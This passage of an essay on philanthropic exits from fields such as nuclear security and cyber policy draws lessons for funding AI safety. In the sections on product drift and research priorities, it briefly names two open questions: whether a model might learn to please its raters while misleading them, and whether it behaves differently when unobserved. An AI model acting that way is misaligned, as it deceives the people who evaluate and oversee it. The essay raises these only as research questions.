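The federal government also began contributing money after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for student fellowships and up to half the cost of university centres that taught foreign languages and regional subjects. Universities had to pay the rest, so they had a stake in the centres from the beginning.

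Ford then relied on a second handover that never happened. In 1966 Congress passed the International Education Act, which promised much more generous support, and Ford cut its own grants partly because it expected the government to replace them. Congress never funded the act. A law that permits spending does not complete a handover, because legislators still have to vote for the money.

Security agencies also paid for some of the work. Harvard's Russian Research Center, which the Carnegie Corporation had helped to start, interviewed Soviet refugees for the Air Force. In 1965 the Army cancelled Project Camelot, a study of the causes of revolutions, after it caused an outcry in Chile. Such projects made people abroad suspicious of American researchers, and historians such as Bruce Cumings have argued that the agencies influenced the whole field. But the agencies did not control what its members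 thought, and area specialists with secure university posts were among the best-informed critics of the Vietnam War.

The field lost much of its justification for public funding when the Cold War ended. In 1996 two national research councils dissolved the joint committees that had guided work on each region. Political science and economics departments increasingly preferred job candidates with general theories to those who knew one country well. Federal support rose after the attacks of September 2001, then fell by about 40% in 2011. In 2025 the Education Department dismissed the staff of the office that ran the programme and cancelled the last year of the centres' grants, and the White House asked Congress to provide no funding for 2026.

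Many professors kept their posts throughout because universities employed them. But support for new students depended on how threatened officials in Washington felt, which is a poor guide to the languages the country will need in twenty years.

### How psychology came to dominate cognitive science

Cognitive science studies how minds work by combining psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made it a priority in the mid-1970s and spent roughly $15 million to $20 million over about a decade on research, training and meetings between researchers from these disciplines. A journal followed in 1977 and a professional society in 1979.

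Forty years later, *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) examined publications, citations and university teaching, and concluded that cognitive science had never become a coherent field. Psychology had absorbed most of the research, and universities did not agree on what students should learn. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) reports on a workshop where professors and government officials were already trying to decide how undergraduate courses should develop.

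Several cognitive scientists rejected this verdict. In *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) said that Núñez and colleagues had used the wrong criteria and that the field was thriving. In *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Gentner (2019) denied that the founders had ever wanted a single theory. Two of them, Don Norman and Allan Collins, agreed when she asked them, though they were recalling events from four decades earlier. She also pointed out that the field's openness had let it take in new ideas, such as neural networks in the 1980s, that a fixed theory might have excluded.

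Gentner agreed, however, that psychology had become too dominant. Two of the four people who founded the journal worked in AI, and the other two were psychologists with a strong interest in it. In 1978 psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in a sample of issues, and by 2008 they wrote more than half. A fuller count of submissions found that the share from psychology fell slightly, from 78% in 2002–2006 to 71% in 2015–2019, so the takeover may have stopped. The share from AI and computer science fell much further over roughly the same years, from 25% to 12%. (Researchers could list more than one discipline.)

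The most likely reason is where people could find jobs. Sloan funded conversations between disciplines, but psychology departments later did much of the hiring, so young researchers who wanted tenure had to impress psychologists. Many AI researchers went into industry, where, as Gentner notes, their projects did not require them to think about the nature of cognition.

New funders also preferred a neighbouring subject, cognitive neuroscience. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* describes how the McDonnell and Pew foundations put up $12 million to join the study of the mind to the study of the brain. The field grew quickly, helped by brain scanners and public money for medical research. Much of what Sloan cared about therefore survived under other names. That might satisfy a funder who mainly wanted discoveries, but it would disappoint one who wanted psychologists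 and AI researchers to keep working together.

### Conflict resolution after Hewlett

From 1984 to 2004, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supported conflict resolution, the use of negotiation and mediation to settle disputes. It spent $160 million on almost 900 grants to more than 320 organisations, according to the foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*. With several other foundations, it helped build 18 university centres, organisations of working mediators, and the professional associations that connected them. From 1992 it put more of its money into work on public policy disputes and international conflicts.

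Mediators found other customers. A 1998 law required every federal trial court to offer an alternative to a full trial, and companies would pay mediators to avoid expensive lawsuits. Universities could charge for degrees and short courses in negotiation. George Mason University's institute, one of the centres Hewlett supported, later became a separate school. But these customers mostly wanted to settle disputes cheaply. A court with a backlog has little reason to pay for mediation in a poor neighbourhood or research on why civil wars start again.

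Hewlett's staff had mattered as well as its money. The CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings* records that in 2002, two years before the foundation left, one of its programme officers was a main organiser of discussions at a conference for the centres. Nobody offered to replace both the grants and the person who brought everyone together.

Work that depends on public bodies and foundations is still insecure. In 2025 the Trump administration took over the US Institute of Peace and tried to close most of the federal mediation service. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that employed some of the country's best-known mediators, announced its closure after 28 years and called it a "wake-up call" for foundations. Hewlett had left the field two decades earlier, so its exit can hardly be the main cause, but these organisations had still not found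 a reliable funder.

### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The clearest warning comes from nuclear security. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had funded research and advocacy in the field since the 1980s, and gave just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020. It decided to stop at the end of 2020, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. In 2021 it announced a final $30 million to be spent over about three years.

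Part of the reason was that MacArthur had set an ambitious target. In 2015 it had made nuclear security one of its "Big Bets", which were large, fixed-term grants with a specific aim. A review found no clear path to either of MacArthur's aims, a stronger international nuclear regime by 2025 or an agreement on weapons material by 2030, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. It also found that grantees had helped to keep governments talking to one another. MacArthur could have chosen a more modest aim, but its new president had other priorities and the head of its nuclear programme had left, so few people inside the foundation were in a position to argue for one.

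#### How large was the gap?

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates that private giving for nuclear issues totaled about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or roughly a third. MacArthur estimated its own share at around 45%. The difference probably depends on which years and grants one counts.

Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to start giving about $10 million a year, which would reduce the eventual gap to $5 million. She also predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Both could be true, because some organisations had hardly any other large donor and Longview's new money might go to different people. Toma also saw an opportunity, since some funders keep weak organisations alive for years with grants too small for them to do good work, and a crisis might persuade a few of those organisations to merge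 or close.

According to MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), the foundation gave ten of the field's main organisations $12.8 million in flexible grants during the programme's last three years, partly to give them time to find other donors. All ten tried, and nearly half found at least some replacement money, but most still worried about how they would keep working as before. A few grantees in another part of the programme noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. The programme had spent $5.5 million on bringing in new people, but many of the field's leaders had been in place for decades, and newcomers had found it hard to establish themselves.

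MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan a programme's end from the start and say clearly when it will come. They had ended this programme earlier than they intended, and at a bad time. Russia invaded Ukraine within a year of the announcement that it would end, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

MacArthur closed several large programmes in these years, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security was in the most trouble because it had so few other funders. Many had already left the field. A commentator in The Hill listed seven other foundations that had stopped funding it, including Rockefeller, Ford and Hewlett, and suggested that they had lost faith in gradual arms control. But at least one of them, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, stopped because the family behind it divided the money and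 closed it.

### Hewlett's cyber policy programme

Cyber policy, which covers computer security, privacy, surveillance and the rules of the internet, is probably the closest precedent for AI oversight. When Hewlett entered the field in 2014, engineers and policy experts often distrusted each other, and very few people understood both subjects. Hewlett gave its programme a time limit, renewed it in 2017 and ended it in 2023.

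The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative spent $163.6 million, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned. The programme began with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. From 2017 it also gave larger and longer grants to a few think tanks, including Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A smaller share of the money went to training journalists.

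The university programmes will probably last. Enrolment has grown, and other universities have started programmes without Hewlett's money. Students' fees give universities a reason to continue, as they did with the biomedical engineering departments that the Whitaker Foundation paid for. It was much less clear in 2023 whether the think tanks could replace Hewlett's grants, and employers still had little demand for graduates trained in cyber policy. Informing Change relied heavily on interviews with grantees, staff and other funders, most of whom had reasons to be generous, so these reports of weakness deserve more trust than the praise.

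Some of the people interviewed thought Hewlett had made itself harder to replace. Its first grants were so large that other foundations may have assumed the field did not need their money. They might have joined if Hewlett had invited them as partners early on. One could also reasonably argue that Hewlett had to start alone, because most foundations avoid work whose results are hard to measure. Hewlett could have made the first grants alone and then limited its share of each organisation's budget after three or four years.

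Later donors had somewhat different interests. In 2024 Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pledged $100 million for cybersecurity, much of it to protect infrastructure and ordinary internet users. This is useful work, but it does not replace a think tank that studies how governments should behave online. The government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, an obvious employer for Hewlett's graduates, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

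The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* calls the programme "indispensable" to the field and predicts that the field will thrive without it. It also acknowledges that Hewlett created interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that was growing anyway. Three years after the exit, nobody appears to have published how many grantees have kept their staff.

### What the exits have in common

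| Field and main funder | Years to exit | Sum | Who paid next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, Rockefeller | 18 (1933–1951) | Under $49 million | NIH, other agencies and industry | Grew enormously and kept its scientific aims |
| Area studies, Ford | About 15 (from 1952) | About $270 million | Federal government and universities | Posts lasted, but public money followed security fears |
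| Cognitive science, Sloan | About 10 (from the mid-1970s) | About $15–20 million | Universities and funders of brain research | Journal and society lasted, but psychology came to dominate |
| Conflict resolution, Hewlett | 20 (1984–2004) | $160 million | Courts, companies and universities | Mediation spread, with less support for peace research |
| Nuclear security, MacArthur | About 40 (from the 1980s) | $130 million from 2015 | Longview and others, in part | Main organisations short of money |
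| Cyber policy, Hewlett | 10 (2014–2023) | $164 million | Universities, with little certain for think tanks | Degree programmes likely to last |

The sums are not adjusted for inflation, and Rockefeller's would be worth more than $500 million today. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the longest programme left its field in the most trouble, so twenty more years of grants do not make up for the lack of another funder. Universities kept what they could teach, and governments and companies kept what they could use, but nobody had much reason to keep paying for advice that governments did not want to hear.

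#### Environmentalism and its members

Environmental groups often gave governments unwelcome advice and still found funding for it. Large foundations helped some of them at the start, as when Ford made early grants to groups that sued polluters. But Muehlhauser found that the movement grew mostly through many small donors, even though nobody stood to profit from causes such as preserving wilderness.

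Small donors tend to give more when a cause is losing. The Sierra Club grew from about 15,000 members in 1960 to more than 100,000 in 1970. Its membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s, when President Reagan's interior secretary wanted to open more public land to mining and drilling. A foundation facing the same political defeats might have concluded, as MacArthur did, that it could no longer see a path to its goal.

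Relying on members' donations has limits. People will give $30 a year to protect a forest they have seen in photographs, but few will give it for a paper on how to verify a treaty. Millions of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, yet nuclear policy research still depended on foundations forty years later. Members also want a clear opponent and regular news of victories, which could push a research organisation towards claims its evidence does not support.

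### Who might pay for AI safety next

AI safety depends on one donor even more than nuclear security did. Based on the figures in Manifund's list, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the field's money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. If it left, the expected total for 2026 would fall from $1.85 billion to about $850 million. The total would fall further once the organisations that pass on its grants ran out of money.

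Coefficient's share of funding is falling because other donors are giving more, which is good news. Those donors gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give more than five times as much in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for the largest part of this increase, and staff of AI companies may soon provide much more. These donors have conflicts of interest, and relying on them could also leave the field dependent on a few companies' share prices, even if it has a dozen funders.

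#### A fall in AI shares

A crash in AI shares could force donors who hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic to cut their grants sharply, especially if they had planned to pay for future grants by selling the shares gradually. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation held most of its money in Hewlett-Packard shares when technology stocks collapsed after 2000. Its assets fell from about $13 billion to under $5 billion within three years, and it cut its grants by more than half.

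There is a good argument for keeping AI shares anyway. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend when the danger is greatest. If AI disappoints, they will have less money but also less to worry about. Investors call this mission hedging. It fails when share prices and technology move in different directions, as they did after 2000, when the Nasdaq, an index full of technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value while internet use kept growing. AI companies could similarly lose half their value from borrowing too much to build data centres, even as their models keep improving.

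Donors could keep most of the benefit of the shares and still protect their grantees by selling enough to cover the next two or three years of grants and holding that money in cash or government bonds. Coefficient would need $2 billion to cover two years at its 2026 rate. Paying multi-year grants in full at the start would have a similar effect, because grantees would already have the money if share prices later crashed.

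#### Government research grants

Public money would spread the risk further, but there is little of it. Transformer reports that most AI safety organisations turn to private donors because American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded about $11 million for research on safe AI systems in a joint programme with Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, with contributions from companies and foundations. The fund equals about 1% of what private donors expect to give in 2026.

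The United States government is also a less promising successor to private funders than it was in 1951. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) describes cancelled projects and reduced hiring since January 2025, and private funders who say they can "fill gaps, not gulfs". Those funders are being asked to replace federal money, which is the reverse of the handover AI safety needs. Other countries may be better prospects. A joint programme is a sensible way to begin because it gives an agency's staff practice in judging safety research, so they could run a larger programme if a serious accident led legislators to fund one.

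#### Drift towards products and general AI research

AI companies are the richest potential successors to philanthropic funders, and they already pay for much safety work. They have strong reasons to prevent a model from insulting customers, leaking private data or deleting a client's files. Much of this work overlaps with research on catastrophic risks, since a method that keeps a model within its instructions could help with both. But companies have weaker reasons to fund work on a problem that is rare, is years away or can be solved only by delaying a product.

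Ideas from AI safety research have already changed purpose when companies adopted them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and in 2022 it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Companies then spent heavily on improving the method, but had less commercial reason to study whether a model might learn to please the people who rate it while misleading them.

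Universities could cause a slower drift. A computer science department that hires a safety researcher will judge their research by the standards of machine learning, where a method that improves performance is easier to publish than evidence that a safety test does not work. After twenty years, the department might have several professors of AI safety whose research differs little from their colleagues'. Something similar happened to cognitive scientists who needed tenure in psychology departments.

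Funders can watch for this at little expense by listing the ten questions they most want the field to answer, such as whether a model behaves differently when nobody is checking, and counting each year how many people work full-time on each. If companies employed plenty of people on seven of them, funders could spend their money on the other three. A field should drop questions it has answered, so whenever a question loses its researchers, funders should ask them whether they solved it or just found better-paid work.

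### Fifteen-year methods and a technology that may change within three

Most of these programmes ran for ten to twenty years, and it took about as long for bioethics to influence hospitals and for law and economics to influence courts. AI safety may not have that much time. Larry Kramer, then Hewlett's president, faced a similar problem when the foundation began paying for alternatives to free-market economics. "We don’t have the time the neoliberals had," he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*5 Academic Institutions Get $40 Million to Promote Rethinking About the Economy*, 2022).

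The case for speed is that the most important decisions may come soon. If AI systems can do most safety research by 2030, a professor appointed in 2029 will have missed the period when human researchers were scarce and valuable. Early rules also tend to last, as they did in bioethics, so it may be worth spending heavily to have good advisers available while governments write the first laws on AI.

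The case for durable institutions is that nobody can predict when a field will be needed. MacArthur stopped funding nuclear security shortly before the risk of nuclear war rose. The free-market economists had waited for decades when the stagflation of the 1970s created an opening for their ideas. Short-term grants also achieve less than they seem to. MacArthur's final grants included $4.3 million for new thinking about nuclear deterrence, and the evaluators found that two years was too short to produce much rigorous research. By the end, the grantees had mainly built a network and started conversations.

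A programme's results in its first few years can be misleading, even if it later succeeds. Bridgespan's *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* describes how the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began supporting policy research and state campaigns against smoking in the early 1990s. Five years later, teenage smoking had jumped, but it then fell for more than two decades. A foundation that demanded results within five years would have stopped before the decline began.

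An evaluation halfway through the Hewlett Foundation's cyber programme raised the same choice, between trying to influence policy quickly and training the next generation of experts (Hewlett Foundation, 2018). If a donor has $500 million earning 4% a year after inflation, and each research post needs $200,000 a year, the returns alone could fund 100 posts indefinitely.

| How long the money should last | Spending a year | Posts | Spent in the first three years |
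|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | $20 million | 100 | $60 million |
| Ten years | $62 million | About 310 | $185 million |
| Five years | $112 million | About 560 | $337 million |

If everything important happens within three years, the permanent endowment will have spent only 12% of its money by then. If AI safety still needs independent researchers in 2045, the five-year plan will have left no money to fund them. The five-year plan would also be hard to carry out well, because it would need 560 researchers in a field that had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Many posts would go to people with little experience or to people already working at other safety organisations.

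The ten-year plan is a reasonable compromise for most of the money. It pays for three times as many posts as an endowment and lasts long enough for a new researcher to become a supervisor and for a university or government to take over the salary. The donor should tell everyone the end date at the start, as MacArthur's staff advised after their exit, and start looking for the next funder in the first year. The contracts should let each research group spend the money on computing instead of salaries, in case AI systems take over much of the work before the ten years end.

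A smaller permanent endowment would still be worthwhile for work that companies and governments will never want to fund. Endowing ten senior researchers who could criticise any AI company or ministry, and the donors themselves, would cost $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. The endowment should hold no AI shares, so that the researchers' income would not depend on the companies they criticise.
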